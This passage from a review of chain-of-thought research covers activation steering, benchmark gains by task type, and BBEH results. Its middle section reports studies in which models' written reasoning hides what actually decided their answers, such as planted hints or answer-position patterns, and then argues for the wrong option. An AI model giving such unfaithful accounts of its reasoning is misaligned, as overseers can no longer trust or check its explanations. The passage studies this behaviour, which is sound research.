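Averaging the directions for a whole task left overall scores about the same as with direct answers, at 46% for Llama and 50% for Qwen. The clear exceptions were the two tasks with long calculations. The averaged direction raised Llama from 9% to 32% on GSM8K and from nearly zero to 48% on Multistep Arithmetic, with similar rises for Qwen. The questions in these tasks may share a direction that gets the model to write out its working.

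### What the answer key could explain

A copied state can produce the correct answer without containing any knowledge of it. If copying a state only made the model pick one of four options at random, about 62 of 250 states from a chain would still give the right letter, and the chance that none would is about 1 in 10³¹. Finding a state that gives the correct answer for nearly every multiple-choice question is therefore not evidence that the model knew the answers.

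Averaging the states doesn't remove this problem. If the correct option is B, the recovering states are by definition the ones that made the model answer B, and they may have little in common beyond a push towards B. Mehrafarin and Konstas intervened at layer 29 of Llama's 32, close enough to the output for such a push to change the answer almost directly.

This explanation is most plausible for the four judgement tasks, which also had the best results. With the directions, both models averaged about 90% on those tasks and about 85% on the algorithmic ones. It would be odd if small models knew what people find funny better than they knew whether a list of moves leads back to the start, but they are easy to push towards one of a few options.

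In the control, rotating the state towards the failed average lowered accuracy to 9% for Llama and 16% for Qwen, so not every average of states from the chain helps. But the states were sorted into the recovering and failed averages only by the answer key, so a push towards the correct option would produce the same contrast. Such a push would also explain why the shared directions failed, since pushes towards A, B, C and D largely cancel when averaged.

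Mehrafarin and Konstas also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, to tell recovering states from failed ones. On questions they hadn't been trained on, the probes scored a random recovering state higher than a random failed one 84% of the time on average for Llama and 80% for Qwen, compared with 50% for guessing. Further checks showed that the probes weren't relying only on a state's position in the chain.

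A push towards one particular letter is a weaker explanation here, because the right letter changes from question to question. But the probes may partly detect whether a state leads to any readable answer, since the researchers counted unreadable answers as failures. On Web of Lies, a yes-or-no task, only 13% of Llama's copied states gave the right answer, and many of the rest presumably gave no clear answer.

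Qwen's results on Causal Judgement are the most suspicious. The probe scored 0.52, barely better than guessing, yet directions built from the same states raised accuracy to 86%. You would expect this if recovering states push the model towards "yes" on some questions and "no" on others. The probe would then find no feature that these states share across questions, but selecting states with the answer key would still find the useful ones for each question.

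Tasks without fixed options provide better evidence that the model contributes something. On one Multistep Arithmetic problem, Llama answered −40 directly and 80 after a chain of thought. With the direction, it wrote four short lines and reached the correct answer, 48. It got 82% of the problems right this way, and it is very unlikely to guess such numbers.

Even here, the comparison with written steps favors the directions. The researchers tried about 140 copied states per problem and used the answer key to pick the correct ones, while the ordinary chain got a single attempt. If a model is right 69% of the time and its attempts are independent, using the answer key to pick the better of two attempts would already raise accuracy to 90%. Real attempts at the same question aren't independent, but a fairer comparison would still give the chain many tries.

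Researchers could test this directly by building directions for wrong answers. For each question, they would choose a wrong option at random, label the states that produce it as "recovering", and repeat the procedure. If the model then gave the chosen wrong answer about 85% of the time, the original result would show only that the method can steer a model to any chosen answer. If wrong answers were much harder to reach, even with equal numbers of states to average, the model's states would favour the correct answer. Mehrafarin and Konstas didn't run this control.

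Another test would count the answers from all the patches on a question without using the answer key. If the correct option came up most often on questions where the chain of thought had ended in a wrong answer, the model's states would contain usable information about the correct one. Nobody has yet shown how to extract it. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained a model to predict each question's direction from the direct prompt alone, but accuracy stayed at the level of direct answering.

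Repeated sampling is a less invasive way to test whether a model could have answered correctly. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) distinguishes problems that a model never solves in many attempts, problems that it solves on another attempt, and chains that could still have succeeded until one particular step. On a two-option task, a model can easily succeed once in several attempts by guessing, so the right answer would have to come up well above the rate of chance to be strong evidence.

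### Steering a model to a wrong answer

There is good evidence that adding a direction to a model's hidden states can push it to a wrong answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, studied five small models, including Qwen 2.5 7B, on tasks with two possible answers. They averaged the hidden states just before chains ending in "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted one average from the other. They then added multiples of the resulting vector to the model's hidden states as it wrote its chain.

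Steering often turned correct answers into wrong ones, much more reliably than random vectors of the same size did, especially in the larger models. The written steps changed to match the wrong answers. In one Sports Understanding question, the steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and concluded that an implausible sentence was plausible. In other cases, it stated true premises and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

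A false premise in a chain may therefore not have caused the wrong answer. LaMDA wrote that being out at home is part of hockey. That false premise may have led the model to answer "yes", or the model may already have been likely to answer "yes" and produced a premise to fit. We can't tell which from reading the chain.

### Chains that leave out what decided the answer

A chain of thought is faithful if it correctly describes what caused the model's answer. The best-known evidence against faithfulness comes from BBH tasks, according to *Lie to Me* (2026). Turpin and colleagues (2023) reordered the options in their prompts so that the correct answer was always in the same position. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often then chose that position when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the chains contained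 detailed arguments for the wrong options but never mentioned the pattern.

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes another version of the experiment, in which the researchers added text that suggested a particular answer. The suggestion changed the models' answers, but again their chains of thought contained no mention of it.

Later studies repeated this kind of test with other hints. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) tested three small models on StrategyQA and two sets of science questions, using hints such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the chains didn't acknowledge the hint.

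They argue that many of these chains are incomplete rather than false, since no short text can list everything that affected an answer. They sampled 16 chains per question from Google's Gemma 3 4B, and on close to 90% of the questions at least one chain mentioned the professor. But one mention doesn't make the other 15 chains informative, and extra samples barely helped when the hint was a hidden label or a pattern of black squares. The patterns are closer to what Turpin and colleagues tested.

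Models also write unfaithful chains when nobody has planted a hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) found that models sometimes seemed biased towards "yes" or "no" and justified their answers with other reasons. The rates were up to 13% for some commercial models, but only 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking switched on. These are much lower than the rates for planted hints, which are designed to catch omissions.

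### Computing an answer or justifying one

*Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes chains of thought that take part in the computation from those in which the model rationalises an answer it has already reached. If the written steps on judgement tasks are mostly rationalisation, that would explain why chain-of-thought prompting helps so little on those tasks.

Cox and colleagues tested this by training a probe on the hidden state just before the chain begins, to predict the answer that the model would give at the end. They used Sports Understanding, a two-option version of Logical Deduction, and two tasks from outside BBH: spotting anachronisms and judging whether behaviour is socially acceptable. Averaged over their five models, the results were:

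| Task | Gain from written steps | Probe score before the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Social judgements | 0 | 0.996 |
| Anachronisms | +1 | 0.996 |
| Sports Understanding | +9 | 0.91 |
| Logical Deduction | +10 | 0.75 |

The probe could predict the final social judgement almost perfectly before the model wrote anything. It did much worse on Logical Deduction, as you'd expect if the model works out the answer along the way. Sports Understanding gained nearly as much from the written steps as Logical Deduction, even though its answers were much easier to predict. The steps can evidently help even when the model leans towards one answer at the start.

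Removing the chain gives similar results. When Cox and colleagues replaced the chains behind correct answers with three dots, the models changed at most 20% of their answers in 18 of 20 model-task combinations. Both exceptions were on Sports Understanding, where Gemma 2 9B changed 52% of its answers, so the written facts seem to have mattered on that task.

A chain of thought can mislead a model that would have answered correctly without it. On Anachronisms, all five models changed more than half of their correct answers when given a chain containing a mistake. Something similar may happen when a model writes its own bad argument. In one Ruin Names question, the task is to pick the funny edit of "counting crows". Llama correctly chose "counting brows" when it answered directly. In its chain, it described this as a play on words but rated it less clever than "mounting crows".

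Commonsense and other "soft" reasoning tasks show the same tendency. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers before and after their chains of thought on five benchmarks, including StrategyQA. Ordinary instruction-tuned models changed their answers only 25% of the time, and on most tasks their confidence barely changed from step to step. Models trained on solutions written by a stronger reasoning model changed their answers 65% of the time.

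In some of these models, whose answers depend heavily on the chain, the steps gradually raised the model's confidence in an answer suggested by a hint but never mentioned the hint. A chain can therefore influence an answer and still misrepresent why the model gave it.

The type of task isn't the whole explanation, however. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took correct chains from Gemma 2 9B, inserted a wrong step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. When their BBH results are averaged by type of task, the model reached a wrong answer 37% of the time on eight algorithmic tasks and 38% on the four judgement tasks. These rates are rough. Two people who checked a small sample of the supposed errors on BBH agreed with only 60% of them, mainly because the scoring program had misread answers that were words or letters.

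Jia and Mu conclude that task difficulty matters more than the kind of error they insert. When they changed a number in a GSM8K chain, Gemma gave a wrong answer only 3.9% of the time. On Multistep Arithmetic, which is much harder for Gemma, the same kind of change led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time. So even in arithmetic, a model may not depend on a particular written step if it can easily redo the calculation.

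## Does the same divide appear outside BIG-Bench Hard?

The same divide mostly appears outside BIG-Bench Hard. Across more than a hundred papers and about twenty other benchmarks, chain-of-thought prompting brings large gains in maths and formal logic, but almost none on commonsense, social and most factual questions. The main exceptions are questions that take several steps of ordinary reasoning, which often show a moderate gain. Chain-of-thought prompting also made most models worse at reading medical records.

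### What 110 papers reported

The broadest evidence comes from Sprague and colleagues, who began by collecting published comparisons of chain of thought with direct answering. They took 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences on machine learning and language processing and kept the 516 that mentioned chain of thought at least twice. Of these, 110 contained relevant comparisons, 1,218 in total on 264 datasets. Given the conference dates, most of the models must be from 2023 or earlier.

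Sprague and colleagues sorted the datasets into 14 categories by type of task, without considering the scores. The average gain from written steps was 14.2 points on symbolic and algorithmic tasks, 12.3 on maths and 6.9 on logical reasoning. Across these three categories, accuracy rose from 45.5% with direct answers to 56.9% with written steps. On everything else, it rose from 56.1% to 56.8%. They don't count this 0.7-point gain as a success, because written steps use extra computation that could instead be used to combine direct answers to several prompts.

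The survey could include only published comparisons. Researchers who see no benefit from chain-of-thought prompting may never report that result, so the true gains are probably a little smaller than those in the survey.

Many published comparisons also let the model reason in its "direct" answer. Ariel and colleagues checked 20 and found that only four had constrained it. But this probably doesn't explain the divide. In their own tests, models asked for only the answer wrote more than 16 tokens on 43% of GSM8K maths problems and 32% of BBH questions, and the long answers to maths problems were more likely to contain reasoning. Unconstrained direct answers should therefore shrink the measured gain from chain-of-thought most on maths.

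### Twenty datasets and 14 models

Sprague and colleagues then ran their own experiments on 14 models from 2023 and 2024, ranging from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The prompts in the main experiments had no exemplars. Direct answers appeared within roughly the first 60 characters of the response, which left little room for reasoning.

This table averages their results over the 14 models, with gains calculated before rounding:

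| Dataset | What it tests | Direct | Written steps | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school maths | 32 | 84 | +52 |
| GSM8K-Hard | The same problems with larger numbers | 13 | 43 | +31 |
| MATH | Competition maths | 22 | 49 | +28 |
| BBH | Mixed tasks | 50 | 66 | +15 |
| ContextHub | Formal logic in everyday language | 41 | 52 | +11 |
| MMLU Pro | Harder exam questions | 43 | 54 | +10 |
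| MuSR: murder mysteries | Finding the killer in a story | 61 | 71 | +10 |
| MuSR: object placements | Where a character would look for an object | 49 | 58 | +8 |
| FOLIO | Formal logic | 58 | 65 | +7 |
| StrategyQA | Yes-or-no questions with hidden steps | 69 | 73 | +4 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 72 | 75 | +3 |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 85 | 88 | +2 |
| WinoGrande | What a pronoun refers to | 72 | 74 | +2 |
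| LSAT: analytical reasoning | Logic games | 26 | 28 | +2 |
| ARC-Easy | Easier school science | 93 | 94 | +1 |
| BiGGen Bench | Free-form responses, graded by a model | 72 | 72 | +1 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical commonsense | 86 | 86 | 0 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| LSAT: reading comprehension | Questions about a passage | 74 | 73 | 0 |
| LSAT: logical reasoning | Evaluating short arguments | 66 | 65 | −1 |
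| MuSiQue | Questions that combine several facts | 64 | 62 | −1 |
| CommonsenseQA | General commonsense | 79 | 78 | −1 |
| SiQA | Social situations | 68 | 67 | −1 |
| MuSR: team allocation | Assigning people to jobs | 56 | 53 | −3 |

Three maths datasets gained far more than any others. The average gain on commonsense came entirely from StrategyQA, since the other four commonsense datasets (WinoGrande, PIQA, CommonsenseQA and SiQA) averaged a gain of zero.

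SiQA, which asks about people's motives, feelings and likely reactions, is the closest of these datasets to BBH's judgement tasks. Nine of the 14 models did slightly worse on it when they wrote out steps. GPT-4o went from 81.5% to 81.9%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 81.0% to 79.7%. The two Gemini 1.5 models lost more than 4 points each, but the scoring program couldn't read about 4% of their step-by-step answers, which explains much of the loss.

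Some gains also came from direct answers that the program couldn't read. With chain-of-thought, GPT-4o mini improved by 11 points on ARC-Challenge, but 10% of its direct answers had been unreadable.

The GPQA result probably isn't meaningful. Every model scored between 18% and 28%, when guessing would score 25%, and GPT-4o did worse than the much weaker Llama 2 7B. That looks more like a fault in the questions or the scoring than a failure of reasoning. Sprague and colleagues class GPQA as maths, and leaving it out raises the average maths gain from 28 points to 37.

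### What happens to a benchmark that mixes both kinds of task

The survey and the experiments classify BBH differently. The survey places it in a category for mixed datasets, so it counts towards the 0.7-point gain outside maths, symbolic tasks and logic, where it had the largest gain of any dataset. The experiments classify the whole benchmark as symbolic.

Neither "mixed" nor "symbolic" fits BBH as a whole, since 12 of its 23 tasks are language tasks and most of those gain little from chain-of-thought prompting. Both labels make the divide look smaller than it is. Calling BBH "mixed" counts the gains on shuffled objects and long sums as non-mathematical. Calling it "symbolic" puts the tasks about jokes and films, which don't gain, in the symbolic group, where they lower the average, and leaves them out of the comparison group.

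Chain-of-thought prompting raised scores on knowledge datasets by an average of 4 points, but that gain came largely from MMLU Pro, which includes many questions that require calculation. The two ARC datasets, which are closer to tests of knowledge, gained less than 2 points on average.

Splitting the benchmarks into finer categories would help, but doing it after seeing the scores is risky. Sprague and colleagues reasonably point out that BBH's Navigate requires counting steps. They also explain the gain on MMLU's Moral Scenarios by noting that each question combines two simpler ones. Almost any question can be described that way, so this explanation would be more convincing if they had given it before seeing the result.

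Some of the largest gains in the survey don't fit the pattern even with this kind of explanation. One was in judging dialogue and another in getting models to state how confident they were.

### The equals sign

Sprague and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify which MMLU questions benefited from written steps, using the words in the questions and the models' responses. Checking only whether the question or the response contained an equals sign worked as well as the whole classifier.

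About 10% of MMLU questions met this condition. The model-by-model results imply that written steps raised accuracy by about 21 points on average on those questions and by less than 2 on the others. On MMLU Pro, about 42% of questions met the condition, and the gains were about 25 points on those questions and 2 on the others. MMLU Pro has a larger overall gain mainly because more of its questions involve equations.

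The paper's best-known number is that "as much as 95%" of the gain on MMLU came from questions with an equals sign. That describes the top of the range, not a typical model:

| Model | Total gain on MMLU | Share from questions with "=" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.0 | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.5 | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 4.2 | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2 | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.9 | 94% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 2.5 | 100% |

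The median across all 14 models is about 62%. Later papers sometimes omit the qualification. Kurtulush, for example, gives the share as 95%. The percentage is also unstable when the total gain is small, as with Llama 3.1 70B, where the total gain is only 1.9 points.

An equals sign is a rough proxy for calculation, and it misses calculations a model does in words. A chain of thought for Web of Lies or Tracking Shuffled Objects may contain no equals sign, although these tasks have some of the largest gains in BBH, so some of the remaining gain on MMLU could come from computation too. The proxy can also count a question that quotes a formula but doesn't require a calculation.

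The proxy also depends on the model's response. If a model doesn't realise that a problem needs an equation, it may not write one, and its failure is then counted among the non-mathematical questions. The classifier that identified the equals sign as a marker was also trained on part of both MMLU and MMLU Pro, so neither is a fully independent test.

The results by subject support the same conclusion, though. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 47% to 88% on MMLU's elementary maths. On MMLU Pro, its largest improvement after maths was in business, from 29% to 46%, and many of the business questions involve calculations about money.

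### StrategyQA, MuSR and the logic games

Sprague and colleagues tested whether the gains outside maths and symbolic reasoning could be due to chance. They made 182 comparisons across 13 datasets and 14 models, so they used a strict threshold of p < 0.00027. Chain-of-thought prompting brought a significant gain in 59 comparisons, 26 of them on MMLU or MMLU Pro.

Chain-of-thought prompting significantly improved StrategyQA results for 10 models. This isn't very surprising, since the questions were designed to need several steps. But GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash all did slightly worse with chain-of-thought, so the benefit may be disappearing in stronger models.

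Chain-of-thought prompting significantly improved the scores of 6 models on MuSR, a set of puzzles based on long stories. In the murder mysteries, the killer is the suspect with a motive, the means and an opportunity. Applying that rule is simple logic, but the model needs common sense to recognise a motive in the story. GPT-4o's score rose from 71% to 88% when it wrote out its steps. It can work through the suspects one at a time, much as it can with the people in Web of Lies.

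On MuSR's team-allocation puzzles, including one solved example in the prompt can change whether written steps help. Without an example, written steps lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy from 55% to 49%. With one, they raised it from 54% to 90% and raised Llama 3.1 70B's from 64% to 89%, but Qwen 2 72B still lost 10 points. On most other datasets, solved examples made little difference to whether written steps helped.

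The LSAT logic games are the clearest exception among the formal tasks. They can be solved by deduction from stated rules, yet writing out steps raised average accuracy only from 26% to 28%. Guessing among the five options would get 20%. These models apparently couldn't carry out the deductions reliably even when they wrote them out.

A task that needs several steps doesn't necessarily gain from chain-of-thought prompting either. There was no gain on MuSiQue, which has questions like what the capital is of the country whose scientist discovered penicillin. On HotpotQA, another set of questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia passages, Ariel and colleagues found a median gain of 0.7 points across 29 open models, about half of them from 2025 or later. Each step in such questions is easy once the model has the fact, and there is little to calculate or keep track of.

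### Later tests of the same claim

Kurtulush ran a preregistered test in 2026 on Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 2.5 32B and Llama 3.1 8B. Writing out steps added 54 to 68 points on GSM8K and MATH, 2 to 5 on MMLU, and 0 to 3 on ARC-Challenge. All three models date from 2024, so the test repeats the comparison with different prompts but doesn't extend it to newer systems.

He had predicted that written steps would be useless or harmful on MMLU and ARC, but found no significant harm. The only significant change was an improvement for Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU, where written steps corrected 80 wrong answers and made 44 correct ones wrong. He used the first 800 questions of each test, so his MMLU sample may not represent all 57 subjects.

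His results on writing Python functions were much less consistent. The step-by-step prompt raised Qwen 2.5 32B from 62% to 85% but lowered Qwen 2.5 7B from 74% to 46%. A program is already a written procedure, and the direct prompt allowed 256 tokens for it, so this isn't a clean comparison between steps and no steps.

Two studies from 2025 found that chain-of-thought prompting can fail on tasks where the model has to learn a new rule from examples in the prompt. In *The Curse of CoT* (2025), it lowered DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 91.9% to 81.7% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 93.1% to 87.2%, although a few models improved. It also made most models worse at picking up a pattern in the artificial-grammar task.

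The other study, *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), tested 12 open models on simple word operations. The models ranged from the original Llama to ones trained on DeepSeek's reasoning. One symbol might mean "replace each word with its opposite" and another "swap the words", so applying both to "Rich Humble" gives "Proud Poor". A fixed procedure solves the task, but exemplars that showed the intermediate result didn't reliably help, because the models could match an example to the wrong step. Marking which step each example belonged to improved the results.

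### Legal reasoning

Law combines stated rules with judgements about whether they apply, so it's unclear which side of the divide it belongs on. One of the larger gains in the survey by Sprague and colleagues was on a legal-argument task.

Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran a more detailed test in *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning*. Using 1,389 Chinese documents on insider trading, they tested 19 models, from GPT-4 to early-2025 systems such as DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Their ordinary prompt already asked for a complete chain of reasoning, so the experiment tests whether prescribing the steps helps, rather than comparing written steps with direct answers.

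The prescribed steps went from how the inside information arose, through who knew it and how they traded, to the law and the penalty. One score measured how much of the legal experts' reasoning the model reproduced:

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prescribed steps | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Chinese | 46.8 | 53.9 | +7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 66.1 | 71.8 | +5.7 |
| o3-mini | 63.6 | 67.4 | +3.8 |
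| DeepSeek-V3 | 65.7 | 62.3 | −3.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.8 | 58.6 | −7.2 |
| QwQ 32B | 65.7 | 55.5 | −10.2 |

All four models specialised in law improved, by 0.2 to 6.7 points. The losses are surprising, because the prompt listed the topics that counted towards the score. Legal experts who read the responses found that the prescribed order led some reasoning models to misapply the law and invent content. Letting each model plan its own steps worked better.

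These scores measure the quality of the reasoning, not how often the models reached the right verdict. DeepSeek-R1 assigned a second score, for logical coherence. It agreed with human experts on 88% of a sample, but among the models' responses to the ordinary prompt, it scored its own highest.

### Medicine

The strongest evidence that written reasoning steps can hurt performance on real-world text comes from clinical text. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, tested 95 models on 87 tasks in nine languages. The tasks used health records, case reports and online consultations, and included classifying diagnoses, extracting drugs or events, answering questions and writing summaries.

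Chain-of-thought prompting lowered the average score of 82 of the 95 models. GPT-4o lost 3.5 points, DeepSeek-R1 2.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 1.6, and weaker models generally lost more. The other 13 models gained between 0.1 and 2.2 points. In a further test of four models with four other pairs of prompts, chain-of-thought prompting still lowered the scores.

Much of this work is finding information in a text and copying it accurately. It requires little calculation, and a chain of thought creates many chances to add or omit a detail. Longer chains were associated with larger losses, even compared with direct answers to the same questions. Losses were smaller when the chain kept to the medical concepts in the record. These are correlations, but they fit that explanation.

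Formatting probably contributed too. For some tasks, the model had to return an event together with all its attributes, so a small mistake could make the whole item count as wrong. In one follow-up analysis, the team excluded models that gave valid responses less than 90% of the time when writing out steps, which suggests that unreadable answers lowered some scores in the main comparison.

Chain-of-thought prompting has a smaller effect on medical exam questions, and the effect depends on the model. *Assessing Large Language Models for Medical Question Answering in Portuguese* used 148 questions. GPT-4o scored 86.5% with the bare question, 88.5% with a brief instruction without steps, and 89.2% with written steps, a total gain of about four questions. Llama 3.1 405B scored 78.4% with both the bare question and written steps.

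Small models can do much worse with chain-of-thought prompting. In *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models*, a step-by-step prompt lowered Gemma 3 1B's score by 6.9 points and Gemma 3 4B's by 3.9 points on a collection of medical questions called MIRAGE. The 1B model's score fell by 22.2 points on questions about medical research asked without the relevant text. These models date from 2025, so some recent small models still fail to benefit from written steps.

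Newer models don't seem to gain much from step-by-step instructions either. *Comparative performance of GPT-4, GPT-o3, GPT-5, Gemini-3-Flash, and DeepSeek-R1 in ophthalmology* reports that adding them didn't improve accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge questions. But several of these models reason without being told to, so the instructions may have barely changed how they answered.

In one study, written steps helped only slightly even on medical questions that require formal reasoning. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) tested six models, including o3 and DeepSeek-R1, on 40 clinical problems that involved comparing outcomes, checking constraints and weighing the probability of harm. Average accuracy was 19.6% with direct answers and 22.6% with written steps, a difference of about one question. The chains often repeated a percentage or a doctor's statement from the problem without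 making the comparison the problem required.

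## Do models trained to reason show the same divide?

Models trained to reason mostly show the same divide. They are far better than ordinary models at counting, scheduling and arithmetic, but often no better at sarcasm, cartoon captions or predicting what people will call a cause. The divide is less clear than on BBH because reasoning also helps with some questions about facts and emotions, and sometimes hurts performance on simple operations with letters.

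### Why BBH needed a successor

By early 2025, the best models scored above 90% on BBH, which left little room to tell them apart. Some open models now also score above 90% when they write out their steps. Ariel and colleagues measured 92.8% for a large Qwen 3.5 model and 92.2% for DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. The same models scored 65.1% and 71.7% when asked for the answer alone, so BBH is saturated only for models that write out steps.

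An average of 92% can also hide weak performance on a few tasks. If a model with that average scored 75% on each of the four judgement tasks, those tasks would account for about half of its errors.

*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) introduced BBEH, which replaces each BBH task with a harder one that tests a similar skill. Google DeepMind kept making the tasks harder until two reference models, one of them a reasoning model, both scored below 70%. Each task has 200 questions, except Disambiguation QA, which has 120.

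| BBH task | BBEH replacement | What the new task asks |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean Expressions | Boolean Expressions | Which expression is true, with facts and sums mixed in |
| Dyck Languages | Dyck Languages | Where a written solution first goes wrong |
| Geometric Shapes | Geometric Shapes | Which shapes a more complicated drawing contains |
| Logical Deduction | Zebra Puzzles | Who has what, from many clues |
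| Multistep Arithmetic | Multistep Arithmetic | The value of a sum that uses newly defined operators |
| Navigate | Spatial Reasoning | What is where, after moves around a structure |
| Object Counting | Object Counting | Totals or differences of counts from a long list |
| Temporal Sequences | Temporal Sequences | When several people can meet, from their calendars |
| Tracking Shuffled Objects | Shuffled Objects | Who holds what after many more swaps |
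| Web of Lies | Web of Lies | Who tells the truth, when some cases stay unknown |
| Word Sorting | Word Sorting | Words in the order of a new alphabet, or the mistake in a sort |
| Penguins in a Table | Buggy Tables | A question about a table with errors to repair |
| Reasoning about Colored Objects | Object Properties | What a collection contains after many changes |
| Date Understanding | Time Arithmetic | Calculations with dates and times |
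| Formal Fallacies | BoardgameQA | What follows from rules that can conflict |
| Sports Understanding | SportQA | Detailed questions about sports |
| Salient Translation Error Detection | Linguini | Linguistics puzzles about little-known languages |
| Hyperbaton | Hyperbaton | The order of adjectives under a new rule, learned from examples |
| Disambiguation QA | Disambiguation QA | What pronouns refer to in harder sentences |
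| Causal Judgement | Causal Understanding | What people would call a cause, and what was necessary or sufficient |
| Movie Recommendation | Movie Recommendation | Which set of films suits the same people |
| Ruin Names | NYCC | The funniest caption for a *New Yorker* cartoon |
| Snarks | SARC Triples | Which of three online replies are sarcastic |

Some BBEH tasks are harder than the BBH tasks they replace and also test different skills. BBH's Hyperbaton and translation tasks rely on knowledge of English and German, but their replacements supply examples from which a model has to work out the rules. Because both replacements depend less on stored knowledge and more on computation over the text, BBEH's average probably favours models that reason at length even more than BBH's did.

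BBEH's main score needs some care. It is an adjusted harmonic mean, which adds 1 to each task's accuracy a (in percent) so that a score of zero doesn't break the formula:

score = 23 / (sum over the 23 tasks of 1 / (a + 1))

A model's worst tasks dominate this score. A model that got 0% on one task and 100% on the other 22 would score only about 19. The paper also gives a micro average, the share of all questions answered correctly. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, scored 44.8 at its "high" effort setting, with a micro average of 54.2.

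Low scores partly reflect answer format. *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (2026) reran BBEH on Llama 3.1 8B, which answered 7.9% of questions correctly, with a harmonic mean of 3.1. The scoring program couldn't extract an answer from 42.9% of the model's responses.

### A reasoning model against an ordinary one

The 2025 paper compares o3-mini (high) with GPT-4o task by task. These are some of the results as of early 2025:

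| BBEH task | GPT-4o | o3-mini (high) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object Counting | 6.5 | 90 | +83.5 |
| Temporal Sequences | 0 | 68.5 | +68.5 |
| Movie Recommendation | 61 | 84 | +23 |
| SportQA | 25 | 26.5 | +1.5 |
| Causal Understanding | 54 | 54 | 0 |
| NYCC (cartoon captions) | 23 | 16 | −7 |
| SARC Triples (sarcasm) | 38.5 | 24 | −14.5 |

In the paper, the advantages across the benchmark were largest on counting, planning, arithmetic and algorithms, and small or negative on commonsense, humour, sarcasm and causation. This pattern is close to the divide on BBH.

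With 200 questions per task, the standard error of each difference is about 4 or 5 points when neither score is near 0% or 100%. The sarcasm result is about three standard errors from zero, so it is probably real, but the caption result is less than two standard errors from zero. The equal scores on Causal Understanding don't rule out a real difference of up to 10 points either way.

The sarcasm task exaggerates differences between models because an answer counts only if all three replies are labelled correctly. If a model has probability p of labelling each reply correctly and the three are independent, its expected score is p³. GPT-4o's score of 38.5% would then correspond to labelling about 73% of individual replies correctly, and o3-mini's 24% to about 62%. The gap per reply would be about 11 points rather than 14.5, and both models would be above the 50% expected from guessing.

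These comparisons don't isolate the effect of reasoning, because o3-mini and GPT-4o are different models with different training. Judging by its name, o3-mini is probably smaller, and it may know less about sport, slang and *New Yorker* cartoons. Reasoning could have helped it on SportQA just enough to make up for missing facts. Some of its large advantage on Object Counting could come from training on similar problems rather than from the steps it writes at test time.

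Movie Recommendation is the clear exception. It depends on taste, and written steps often lowered scores on the BBH version, yet o3-mini scored 23 points higher than GPT-4o, a difference of more than five standard errors. Written steps may help on the new version because it asks for a comparison of whole sets of films. A model can judge each film separately, write down those judgements, then combine them for each set and compare the totals. This is a guess, and a difference in knowledge of films or their audiences could also explain the result.

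### Where BBEH scores stand in 2026

Scores have risen a lot since that comparison. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, the page for an open model with about 31 billion parameters, gives these figures:

| Model | BBEH score |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 74.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 64.8 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 53.0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 33.1 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 21.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B, without thinking | 19.3 |

These scores appear to be micro averages. The BBEH paper gives the older Gemma 3 27B a micro average of 18.8 and a harmonic mean of 4.9, and only the micro average is close to 19.3. The right comparison for Gemma 4 31B's score is therefore o3-mini's micro average of 54.2, not its better-known harmonic mean of 44.8. By micro average, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 nearly matches the best published result at the start of 2025.

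The strongest commercial models of late 2026 would probably do even better, but few developers publish BBEH results. LLM Stats' *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* leaderboard lists only nine models, led by Gemma 4 31B.

Google DeepMind doesn't break the Gemma scores down by task, so it is unclear whether the divide has narrowed. If Gemma 4 31B did no better than o3-mini on causation, sport, sarcasm and captions, where o3-mini averaged 30%, it would need about 84% on the other 19 tasks to reach its 74.4% average. O3-mini scored 59% on those 19, and 84% is quite plausible for a newer reasoning model. The 20-point rise in the average is therefore equally compatible with no progress and large progress on the other four tasks.

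### The same model with thinking on and off

A better test keeps the model fixed and switches its built-in reasoning mode, usually called thinking, on or off, or changes its effort level.

The largest differences are in counting. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) tested a Qwen model and a Gemma model on finding a numbered record in a long text and on counting the records in a category. Thinking raised Qwen's accuracy on the counting task from 32% to 96% and Gemma's from 30% to 62%. Gemma became less accurate as the count increased, while Qwen's accuracy stayed high.

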